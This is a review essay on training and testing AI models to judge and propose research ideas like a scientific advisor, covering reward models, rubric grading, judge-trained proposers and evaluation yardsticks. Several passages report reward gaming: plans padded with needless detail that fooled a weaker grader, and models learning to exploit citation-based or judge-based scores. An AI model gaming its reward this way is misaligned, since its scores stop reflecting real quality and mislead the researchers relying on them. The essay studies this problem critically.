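The survey behind *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* collected far more judgments than any advisor could give. Bao, Evans and their colleagues invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate ideas based on their own papers. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, leaving out the paper's hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses, and each scientist received five. The scientists rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, which produced 25,139 sets of ratings.

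Bao and colleagues used these ratings to train a reward model with 14 billion parameters. They ranked each scientist's five hypotheses and paired each one with the next in the ranking, which gave four pairs. They trained the model with the Bradley–Terry formula, adding a margin that grew with the difference in ratings, so a hypothesis rated 9 had to outscore one rated 2 by more than a 6 had to outscore a 5. The other six possible pairs follow logically from these four, and including them made the model memorise its training pairs. It got about 90% of those right but fewer than 60% of new ones.

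The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on biologists | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained on social scientists | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The general-purpose models did badly partly because they gave nearly every hypothesis a fairly good score, while the scientists rated weak ones harshly. When the models compared two hypotheses directly, they were right 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question and kept its meaning the same. These were 2025 models, and the gap may have narrowed now that much stronger ones are available.

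Bao and colleagues also report that their model exceeds the 61.0% agreement between human reviewers. That figure comes from conference reviews, so it is only a rough guide to how well another scientist would have predicted these ratings. It is also fairly easy to beat. Two independent judges who each pick the better idea 70% of the time would agree with each other on only 58% of pairs, while a model that always picked the better idea would agree with each judge on 70%. An accuracy in the high 60s could therefore be close to the best possible or well below it, depending on how noisy the scientists' ratings were.

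The three qualities were quite distinct. A model trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis 41% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When an advisor marks only which of two plans he prefers, his choice combines such qualities, and a model has to separate them before it can predict how he would trade one for another.

This reward model didn't learn any one scientist's taste. Each person supplied only about four pairs per quality, which provide at most about four bits of information. Training also left out the fourth rating, willingness to pursue an idea, which is closest to an advisor's decision. That rating depended more on who gave it. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any hypothesis, however highly they rated it. All the scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses,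 which may have made some less willing to pursue them.

Bao and colleagues tried to capture individual views by adding a scientist's own ideas to the general-purpose models' prompts. This helped in most settings, though it made no significant difference overall for the Deep Research model. No model's ratings ever correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings.

What a model learns from pooled judgments depends on their source. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 existing judges on ideas extracted from machine-learning papers. Scientific Judge, which was trained on citations, scored highest of these on pairs that differed in citations, at 60.6%, but it scored only 51.6% on pairs in which conference reviewers had accepted one paper and rejected the other. Xin and colleagues then trained their own 8-billion-parameter reward model on 19,670 pairs drawn from reviews, citations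 and artificial comparisons. It scored 72.4% on the citation pairs and 67.8% on the review pairs.

It also agreed with two experts on 98% of the pairs comparing a human idea with an AI-written one. This result may be less impressive than it looks, because the artificial training comparisons included pairs of the same kind, and the model could have learned to recognise machine-written prose.

### Turning papers into criteria

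Critiques contain reasons, but few critiques are public. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) therefore had language models write grading criteria instead. They were inspired by apprenticeships in which an advisor sets a goal and criticises the student's plan before she carries it out.

One model read each published paper and picked out up to three insights. For each insight, it described the problem as the authors had faced it and listed 15 things a good plan would need. A second model cut each list to ten and kept the best problem from each paper. The machine-learning training set contained 6,872 of these problems.

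The model in training saw only the problem and wrote a plan for it. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan with the ten criteria in front of it. It also checked for general faults such as vagueness, unnecessary cost and overlooked flaws. The reward was

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{10} - \text{penalty}$$

where the penalty applied to plans that were longer than 750 words or in the wrong format. A plan that met seven criteria within the limit earned 0.7. The grader was no more capable than the model it graded, but it had the criteria, and it is easier to check a plan against a list than to write one.

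For the breakfast paper, this method might produce a criterion that the plan must check whether schools on both sides of the cutoff had similar scores beforehand. That is something like the advisor's critique, though the paper never mentions it. But the method might also require the plan to use a cutoff, and an equally good plan that used a lottery would then lose a point. In a real example with the same weakness, the problem was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools, and one criterion required a trial-and-error method modelled on how people learn to use tools. This looks like the paper's own solution, and other methods might have worked.

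Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts judged each of 100 problems, with 45 minutes for each judgment. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan on 31 problems and the earlier plan on 2. Although the preference was consistent, the average score rose only modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also judged 84% of the criteria to be necessary for a good plan.

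| What the experts compared | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The trained model wrote more thorough plans, but the experts found them harder to follow and needlessly complicated. Goel and colleagues think the grader was poor at judging cost and effort. A model graded on a list of ten requirements can gain points by adding things, but an advisor also has to tell the student what to leave out.

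The grader's mistakes also mattered more as training continued. After about 120 steps, the scores it gave kept rising, but the scores from a stronger model stopped improving. The later plans contained unnecessary details that seem to have misled the weaker grader. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100.

In a side experiment with a smaller model, they compared learning from criteria with copying examples. Before training, the model's plans satisfied 12.0% of the criteria, according to a stronger grader. After fine-tuning on model-written summaries of the papers' solutions, this fell to 3.4%. The model copied the summaries' style, down to the first word, but began to ignore explicit requirements. Reinforcement learning with the criteria raised the share satisfied to 21.7%, and to 29.7% with a better grader and other changes. The summaries were poor examples, since they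 satisfied only 24.1% of the criteria, but Lin and colleagues also found that imitation made their model worse at proposing experiments.

Some of what the models learned carried over between fields. A model trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning problems, as graded by other models. This is encouraging for teaching sound planning, but it is far from teaching one advisor's taste. The criteria came from thousands of papers by different people, and the model was given the research problem instead of choosing it. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave judgments of novelty and value to human researchers.

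### Records of real supervision

No published model appears to have learned from the full record of one advisor's supervision, including meeting notes, rejected plans and successive drafts. In the closest attempt, *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) tried to work out one reviewer's criteria from margin comments on students' research proposals.

The dataset contained 192 comments by this reviewer on 12 proposals, and 118 comments on seven of the proposals were used for training. A language model read the training comments and listed the criteria they seemed to reflect. It then used these criteria to predict what the reviewer had written about particular passages, compared its predictions with the real comments, and revised the criteria. Repeated revision increased the number of criteria from five to nine.

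The same model also rated how well its predictions matched the reviewer's comments on three held-out proposals. The average rating rose from 3.00 out of 10 without criteria to 3.42 with the revised criteria. Repeated runs without criteria typically varied by 0.57, so the increase is at most weak evidence that the model had learned anything about the reviewer. The task was also easier than real reviewing, because the model was told which passages the reviewer had commented on, and much of an advisor's skill is noticing what needs a comment.

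In one prediction, the model commented on the right subject but missed the flaw in the student's reasoning. The student had listed as a limitation that training on large medical datasets takes a lot of computing power. The reviewer replied that only training needs this power, not everyday use, and asked whether that wasn't actually an advantage. The model's comment praised the student for acknowledging the constraint.

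Most of the nine criteria concern scholarly writing, such as missing citations, marketing language and unclear wording. A few come closer to research taste. The reviewer objected to research questions too broad for a bachelor's thesis, and to a plan to recruit 50 healthcare workers and 50 teachers, which seemed unrealistic for a project of that size. With so few examples, a model can learn that the reviewer cares about feasibility but not which plans he would consider feasible.

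The comments came from *Exposía*, a public collection of student proposals from a German university (Zyska, Rozovskaya et al., 2026). It includes first drafts, comments from instructors and other students, longer reviews and the revised proposals. The first release has 55 proposals and 2,253 comments, and the second adds 171 proposals and 4,773 comments. The collection is unusually complete, but the students were undergraduates on an introductory course. They wrote about assigned topics, so the collection can show how an instructor improves a plan but very little about how an advisor chooses a problem.

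Exposía also shows how hard it is to get students' consent. All 35 instructors across the two years agreed to release their material, but only 34% of the students who completed the course agreed in the first year and 39% in the second. As a result, 184 of the 306 reviews in the first release refer to a proposal that nobody outside the course can read. Consent would probably be even harder to get for doctoral supervision, because a student's notes may contain ideas she hasn't published, and a frank discussion of why a project failed may involve colleagues who never agreed to take part.

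Even with everyone's consent, one advisor produces few examples. An advisor who helps choose a project once a month for 30 years makes 360 decisions, while Xin and colleagues used 19,670 pairs. A model that already understands the field may need far fewer pairs than that, but some of the 360 decisions must be held out to test it. Advisors comment on drafts much more often, but mostly about smaller matters.

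The record also leaves out much of what the advisor knew. A note like "go with the second one, as discussed" is useless without the discussion. Advice depends on the student, too. The advisor might approve a dull but safe version of the breakfast study because the student's funding runs out in June, and tell another student to attempt something riskier. A model trained only on the plans and verdicts would attribute the difference to inconsistent taste, or the first approval to a preference for dull projects.

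Peer review provides more data because some conferences publish the reviews and the authors' replies. *GoodPoint* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to write feedback from these exchanges. Its developers first fine-tuned it on comments that the authors' replies had shown to be valid and actionable, using about 6,000 papers. They then trained it to prefer valid comments to invalid ones. In the replies, people who know the work say whether an objection was right, which is a check that an advisor's critique usually lacks. But authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to agree with a reviewer. The exchange also begins after the authors have chosen the problem and run the experiments.

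Developers can also build an AI mentor without any advising records. For *METIS*, Kumar, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave a language model written instructions, published research advice and tools for searching the literature. AI judges preferred its answers to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 71% of the time and to GPT-5's 54% of the time, and 50 surveyed users rated its helpfulness 4.22 out of 5 on average. But its advice comes from general guidelines and what the model already knew, so these results can't show whether a model can learn from one advisor.

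## Does a model that judges ideas well also propose good ones?

An advisor hopes his student will eventually bring him good problems, not only recognise the good ones he shows her. Good judgment could help her do this by letting her write down many ideas and keep the best one.

Suppose one in ten of a researcher's ideas is good. If she writes 20 independent ideas and recognizes every good one, she has an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of finding at least one. If all 20 are versions of the same idea, her chance is still 10%, however well she judges. Errors of judgment also make selection less useful. The models that Ho and colleagues tested approved 91.8% of sound plans and 74.0% of unsound ones. If one plan in ten is sound, keeping only those approved by a model with these rates raises the share of sound plans to just 12%.

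Developers can also use a judge to train the model that proposes ideas, so that it produces more good ones.

### Training a proposer with a judge

Tong and colleagues built Scientific Judge, a model that predicts which of two papers will be cited more, and used it to train Scientific Thinker. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Its training set had 4,000 papers from January to July 2025.

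For each paper, Scientific Thinker writes a group of $G$ ideas, and Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for idea $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 if it loses.

Suppose the paper found that free school breakfasts raise test scores, and the model writes four follow-ups, which make six pairs. The table shows how Scientific Judge might rank the follow-ups. The last column shows each reward after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as was done when training Scientific Judge.

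| Idea | Wins | Reward | Value in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Does the benefit last until graduation? | 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B: Do free lunches work as well? | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C: Does the result hold in a neighbouring state? | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D: Which brand of cereal works best? | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

Training then makes ideas like A and B more likely and ideas like C and D less likely. The verdicts don't have to be consistent. If Scientific Judge preferred C to A, then A, B and C would win two comparisons each, and training would make only ideas like D less likely.

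Every comparison has one winner, so the rewards in a group always average 0.5. If all four ideas are poor, the best one still earns the full reward. An advisor could tell the student to drop the topic, but this method provides no such feedback.

Scientific Judge was also working on unfamiliar material. It had been trained on the abstracts of finished papers, but an abstract that a model writes for a study nobody has run can include any finding.

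### How far the result is circular

Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Thinker by having the trained and untrained versions each propose a follow-up to each of 200 papers. Three other models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea had more potential impact. The trained version won 81.5% of the contests with 30 billion parameters and 76.5% with 4 billion. On 200 papers published after the training papers, it won 83.0% and 76.0%. The larger version also competed against the three voting models, winning 54.2% of the contests on average, up from 30.3% before training.

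Scientific Judge didn't do the voting, so the test isn't fully circular, but language models may share preferences that have little to do with good research. A comparison by Tong and colleagues suggests how much this matters. They trained another copy of the larger model with rewards from the ordinary language model from which they had built Scientific Judge. This copy won 73.0% of its contests on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the later set.

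If training had done nothing, each version would have won about half of its contests. On the first set, the copy's win rate was 23 percentage points above that level and Scientific Thinker's was 31.5 points above it. So a judge that had never been trained on citations could produce nearly three quarters of the improvement on that set, and about 60% on the later papers. Most of what Scientific Thinker learned may therefore be how to write ideas that language models vote for. Some of those ideas may be better, but the votes of other language models can't show whether they are.

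Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. Two earlier studies with human judges show how much difference carrying out ideas can make.

### Ideas that researchers judged and then carried out

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers in language processing with ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. All the ideas concerned better ways to prompt language models. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or computer code, and had ten days to write a proposal. The model wrote one on the same topic. Another model then rewrote all the proposals in a common style, and in a small check, experts could not tell which ones people had written.

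The model produced 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. After these were written out as full proposals, the model compared them in pairs over five rounds, and the study used the ones it ranked highest.

Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the model's ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The human ideas were probably not their writers' best. Most of the writers had come up with their ideas for the study, and on average they ranked them in the top 43% of their past ideas.

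The model was much worse at judging new ideas than an earlier test had suggested. Before the study, Si and colleagues tested it on pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals, and it picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. On the new ideas, it agreed with the human reviewers only 53.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time, so there was little consensus for the model to match. Its success with completed papers was a poor guide to its success with untested ideas, which Tong and colleagues also used Scientific Judge to assess.

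In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from them. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a four-page paper, which four or five reviewers scored without knowing the source of the idea.

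| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more in score than the human ideas on every measure. Their final scores were lower, but with 43 projects, the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant when each project counted once.

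Before an idea was carried out, reviewers often assumed that its method would succeed. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments worked, but that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The model also planned some studies that were too expensive to run. One reviewer was excited that a proposal would have native speakers of several languages rate the outputs, but the researcher who carried it out had to use a language model instead. This happened to six of the model's ideas and none of the human ones, although leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

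The early scores barely predicted which projects would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. There were too few projects to rule out a moderate correlation, but these results don't support choosing projects by such scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so its poor results are weak evidence of what current models would propose. The problem with judging plans in advance is harder to dismiss, because experienced researchers overrated the model's ideas.

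### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

IdeaTaste compares proposals with later research instead of asking anyone whether an idea sounds good. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to 2025, and Zhong and colleagues compared them with papers published from January to August 2026. The comparison covered four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research.

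The first comparison covers the literature each document cites. If a proposal cites 20 earlier papers, a 2026 paper cites 30, and 10 appear in both lists, the two documents share 10 of 40 sources, or 25%. Zhong and colleagues match every proposal with the 2026 paper closest to it and average the overlaps. Call this average $a$. They then match every 2026 paper with its closest proposal, which gives a second average, $b$. The final score is

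$$\text{citation score} = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

so a low average in either direction keeps it low. Suppose a model writes the same proposal 300 times, and it overlaps 20% with one human paper but only 1% with the typical one. The averages are 0.20 and about 0.01, and the score is about 0.02.

To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compares each human paper with the five most similar proposals and records which headings match. Each heading has a weight of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the share of human papers that match a similar human paper under that heading, so rarer matches count for more. In machine-learning systems, 28% of human papers shared a problem with a similar human paper, but only 4% shared an approach, which gives the problem a weight of 1.8 and the approach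 a weight of 4.6.

Even researchers in the same area rarely do the same thing. Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers in machine-learning systems against one another and got 20.8% for citations and 13.6% for ideas. They call such scores the human level. Across all areas, the models averaged about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. Each standard set had only 300 proposals, far fewer than the number of human papers. When two of the models wrote as many proposals as there were human papers, their scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

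Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models find the right research directions but fail to turn them into the right approaches. For example, some AI models are split into many specialised parts, which a computer must keep loading into memory. In one paper, human researchers retrained the component that chooses the parts so that it would reuse those already loaded. One AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need next.

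The evidence that models find the right directions is weaker. When Zhong and colleagues assigned DeepSeek-V4-Flash topics and let it see earlier proposals, it covered most of the tasks that people worked on in automated research. Without this help, its proposals covered 36 different tasks, compared with 200 for the same number of human papers. In this respect, the model resembled a student who hasn't yet learned to choose a topic without her advisor. The proposals were narrow in other ways too, as were the hypotheses that models wrote for the survey of 6,749 scientists.

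### Proposals that nobody else pursued

To find out whether the unmatched proposals were missed opportunities, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to score 96 proposals and 96 human papers without telling them which were which. Half of the proposals had a matching human paper.

| Average score out of 100 | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals with a match | 39.2 | 54.2 |
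| Proposals without a match | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| Human papers with a match | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Human papers without a match | 49.0 | 72.4 |

The reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were the least likely to succeed, so Zhong and colleagues consider them weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. That is probably true of most of them. But an average over 48 proposals can't rule out a few excellent ones, and a real missed opportunity might look unpromising, which would explain why everyone had missed it.

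The comparison also favours the human papers because they report completed work, and projects that failed early never became papers. Reviewers could also often guess the source. They labelled 86% of the proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-generated, and their guesses may have affected the scores they gave.

Matching people's choices was a poor sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched more human ideas than any of the others but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and was rated 46.9, close to the human papers. Perhaps Llama's proposals were vague enough to resemble many papers. In any case, a model that perfectly predicted what researchers would do next would also predict their fads and mistakes.

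The human level may also be out of reach for anyone whose knowledge ends in December 2025, because a paper from August 2026 and the papers it matches can all respond to a discovery made in spring 2026. Several of the models tested were small and inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results don't show how the strongest models would do.

### Choosing among one's own experiments

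Kanke's study, rTaste, used some of the strongest models of October 2026. Each model read a paper, proposed five small experiments and ranked them, so the study tested proposing and judging together. The AI judges considered about three in five of the experiments from the four larger models sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models.

Most of the new experiments were not surprising. Kanke also had each model list ten follow-ups to every paper, and 44% of the proposed experiments appeared on one of these lists. Of the 194 sound, valuable and new experiments, 73 went beyond the original paper in a way that the AI reviewers thought few researchers would suggest. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed two thirds of all the experiments that did this.

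The models were much less successful at choosing among their own experiments. Their top choice matched the AI judges' in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but always picking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well. The models tended to write the more obvious experiments first. The first appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the fifth. The models ranked the experiment they had written first as their top choice in 47% of cases.

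Asking another model to choose didn't help. When Kanke showed the same five experiments to fresh copies of the six models, the copies also favoured the obvious ones. They were less likely than a random pick to put first an experiment that was unobvious and went beyond the paper.

Here the models could propose unusual experiments but would probably have discarded them. An obvious experiment can still be the right one to run, for example if it checks a doubtful claim. AI models decided which experiments were most valuable, and they too favoured obvious follow-ups, so human researchers might have valued the unusual ones more.

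### Telling whether an idea is new

Systems that generate ideas usually rely on a language model to discard the unoriginal ones. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested whether models can do this. They searched the reviews of a 2026 machine-learning conference for comments on originality, and took novel ideas from highly rated papers that most reviewers had called original and none had called unoriginal. They paired these with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single attempt, without reading any literature, and assumed that the human idea in each pair was more novel. A computer science professor checked 30 of the pairs, including 25 that their strongest AI judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time.

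Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects. One version told the model that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, while another only asked which idea was novel. GPT-5.4's verdicts differed between the two versions on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the second, falling below 50%. This inconsistency is a problem even if some of the assumed answers are wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

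Showing the models related papers helped less than one might expect and sometimes misled them. One model correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, but after seeing a paper about each concept, it dismissed the idea as merely combining existing work. Many good ideas combine existing concepts, so the judge has to decide whether the combination achieves something new.

Sternlicht and colleagues also had models compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker system. Changing the instructions reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average, and changed the stronger system's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. Tong and colleagues asked about impact, not novelty, so their results may be more stable. But Scientific Thinker's 54.2% win rate against the leading models is close enough to an even split that a much smaller effect could reverse it.

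Newer models seem to judge novelty better than their ordinary answers suggest. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgment, the model correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied. But only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly, because they described related papers as if they had already answered part of the question. When Zyskind built the answer from the model's judgment and separate checks of the cited papers, the share rose to 95%. Without such a step, a student who asks the model about a new idea might wrongly conclude that someone has already done most of it.

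### Where the link breaks

Good judgment can improve proposals even if the model writing them stays the same. In the 2024 study, Si also picked 49 of the model's ideas by hand to replace the ones it had ranked highest. Only 17 ideas were in both sets. Reviewers gave the hand-picked set an overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the model's selection. However, only one person picked the ideas, and the reviewers scored only the plans. Lin and colleagues provide firmer evidence from real experiments, where a model trained mostly on another model's predictions proposed better changes than that other model did.

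The benefit depends on how much of a score reflects quality. Suppose an idea scores $s$ points above average, and $R$ is the reliability of the score, which Hesselberg and colleagues put at 0.18 to 0.29 for a single grant reviewer. In the simplest statistical model, the idea's expected advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = R\,s$$

where $q$ is how far its true quality is above average. With those reliabilities, an idea that scores 3 points above average would be only 0.5 to 0.9 points better, and the rest of its lead would be luck. The best-looking of 200 ideas usually has a higher score than the best-looking of four, but it has also usually had more luck. This may be one reason why the model's ideas lost so much when Si and colleagues had them carried out. The model had picked them from about 200 candidates per topic, and the human reviewers may have been impressed by the same superficial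 features.

Training on a judge's verdicts can make this worse, because the proposer learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the judge eventually did worse than guessing unless the researchers kept correcting it with real results. Scientific Judge received no such corrections while training Scientific Thinker.

A model trained on a judge's scores also can't learn from them what the judge ignores. In the 2024 study, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty and excitement but barely with feasibility (0.10). A model trained on scores like these would learn to propose exciting projects that might be impossible to carry out. One trained on the rankings in Kanke's study would learn to propose the obvious next step, and might stop proposing the unusual ideas it had before.

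## How to test whether taste has been passed on

To show that a model has acquired an advisor's taste, researchers need a way to measure whether its choices are good and a way to trace its judgment back to the advisor. Researchers already use several measures of good choices, but few studies have tried to trace a model's judgment to one person.

### Five yardsticks

| Yardstick | What it measures | How a model could score well without taste | How long the answer takes |
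|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Whether the model prefers the ideas that certain experts prefer | Learn the experts' favourite topics and techniques | Hours to weeks |
| Citations | How much other researchers refer to a paper | Favour fashionable topics and famous projects | One to several years |
| Journal tier | Which journals accept the finished paper | Learn which topics each journal publishes | Often more than a year |
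| Resemblance to later papers | Whether researchers went on to do what the model proposed | Propose the obvious next step, or many vague ones | Months to a few years |
| Results of experiments | Whether the chosen experiments worked | Choose safe experiments, or exploit a flaw in the score | Minutes to decades |

A long wait makes a test less useful. Developers will have replaced a model by the time anyone knows how often other researchers cite the projects it chose. Researchers can avoid the wait by testing the model on old papers, but its training data may describe how those papers turned out.

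A model can also score well by exploiting the way a test was built. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, checked a pilot test of taste in design. The experts' preferred item came first in 95.6% of the 250 pairs, so a program that always picked the first item would get that score. A program that only looked for a word in the filenames that gave away the answer would score 91.2%. Randomizing the order of the items and renaming the files fixes both problems. Research plans can contain similar clues, such as length and polish, which are harder to remove.

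### The speed of citation

*TastyBench*, by Mahajan and colleagues, shortens the wait for citations by measuring how fast a paper gains them. They fitted a straight line to each paper's citation count:

$$C(t) = a + bt$$

Here $C(t)$ is the number of citations after $t$ months and $b$ is the paper's citation velocity. A paper whose count rises steadily from 10 in month 5 to 40 in month 15 has a velocity of 3 citations a month.

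One test started with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read a summary of each paper's central idea and chose between papers two at a time. The resulting rankings were poor predictors of citation velocity over the first 15 months. Telling the models that only citation velocity mattered didn't help.

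With only 38 papers, a ranking unrelated to citations can easily show a correlation of 0.3 in either direction by chance, so the test could have missed a modest ability. Every paper also had at least 20 citations, so the test excluded the complete failures an advisor would most want to avoid. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's full introduction and methods, the correlation reached 0.525, but those sections often discuss the results.

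Velocity favours improvements that other researchers can use immediately. An idea that takes five years to catch on scores even worse on velocity than on eventual citations. Mahajan and colleagues themselves suspect that citations are a flawed proxy.

### Guessing the missing experiments

Zhong and colleagues could judge their models' proposals only after other researchers had published their 2026 papers. Another method avoids this wait by using a finished paper. Researchers hide everything except its main finding and ask a model which further experiments the paper should contain.

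A trial of this method in July 2026 used four recent papers on AI safety and seven models, each of which could make up to 64 proposals per paper. Between them, the models proposed all eight of the hidden experiments from one paper, but only two of the seven from another. The five they missed all concerned a training technique that the visible text didn't mention. Some of the models' other proposals for that paper were sensible, such as asking someone who hadn't seen the training data to find the phrases that made the model misbehave, but they scored nothing because they weren't among the paper's experiments.

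The trial therefore measured how well models predict what particular authors did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the more capable Claude Fable 5 on all four papers, which would be surprising if the score mainly reflected good judgment. The generous limit also meant that models didn't have to choose among experiments, whereas an advisor whose student suggested 64 would want to know which three to run.

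### Claude's next steps

The comparison in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is closer to an advisor's everyday decisions. Anthropic examined sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave several Claude models the work up to that point and had them suggest the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

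Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic points out that the comparisons favored the models, because it had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

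The overall result therefore depends on how often researchers go wrong. If $w$ is the share of moments that resemble the first set, a model with these win rates would beat the researcher in a share of comparisons equal to

$$0.64w + 0.20(1 - w)$$

This comes to 42% if the two kinds of moment are equally common. The model would win half the comparisons only if about 68% of the researchers' moves had room for improvement.

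Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions either, so the judge had to guess where they would have led, while the researcher's step was known to have led to a detour. A cautious suggestion can look wise beside a known failure. The judge was also a Claude model and may have been biased toward reasoning like its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. It shows that Claude was improving, but not that it had overtaken the researchers.

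### Contamination and training on the yardstick

A test is contaminated if the model's training data included the answers or strong hints about them. A model trained on a hundred papers praising a certain method doesn't need taste to predict that the original paper did well. Asking the model whether it remembers a paper is unreliable. In the trial with hidden experiments, two Claude models claimed to recognise a paper, but at least one of them had been released before the paper appeared. Unpublished plans, or papers too recent to be in the training data, are safer. Kanke used papers that appeared no more than about two months before the test.

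Training a model on the measure used to test its taste causes a different problem. If mentioning fashionable techniques raises a plan's predicted citations more than good design does, a model trained to maximise predicted citations will learn to mention them. Its score will rise, and its developers may mistake this for better taste.

Developers need to test the model on a different measure from the one they trained it on, for example by training it on citations and testing it on the results of experiments. Testing it on held-out cases with the original measure isn't enough, because a model that has learned to exploit that measure can do so on new cases too. Developers also need to keep the second measure out of later training. If they repeatedly choose the version of the model that does best on it, it gradually becomes a training target too.

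### Two copies and two advisors

Even a perfect yardstick can't show who taught the model. That takes a comparison between teachers.

Suppose A and B are equally respected advisors in the same field. Researchers collect the same amount of material from each, including comments on drafts, meeting notes and rejected plans. They fine-tune one copy of a model on A's material and another copy on B's. They then show both advisors pairs of new project plans, and each advisor privately chooses the plan he would pursue. Finally, each copy predicts both advisors' choices.

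The table gives invented results. Before training, the model predicted 60% of each advisor's choices.

| | A's choices predicted | B's choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on A | 72% | 65% |
| Copy trained on B | 64% | 71% |

The 72% in the top left has three parts. The model was right 60% of the time before it saw anything from either advisor, which reflects its general competence. The copy trained on B's traces predicts A's choices 64% of the time, and those 4 extra points come from whatever A's and B's traces have in common, mainly the standards of their field. The other 8 points come from training on A's traces instead of B's.

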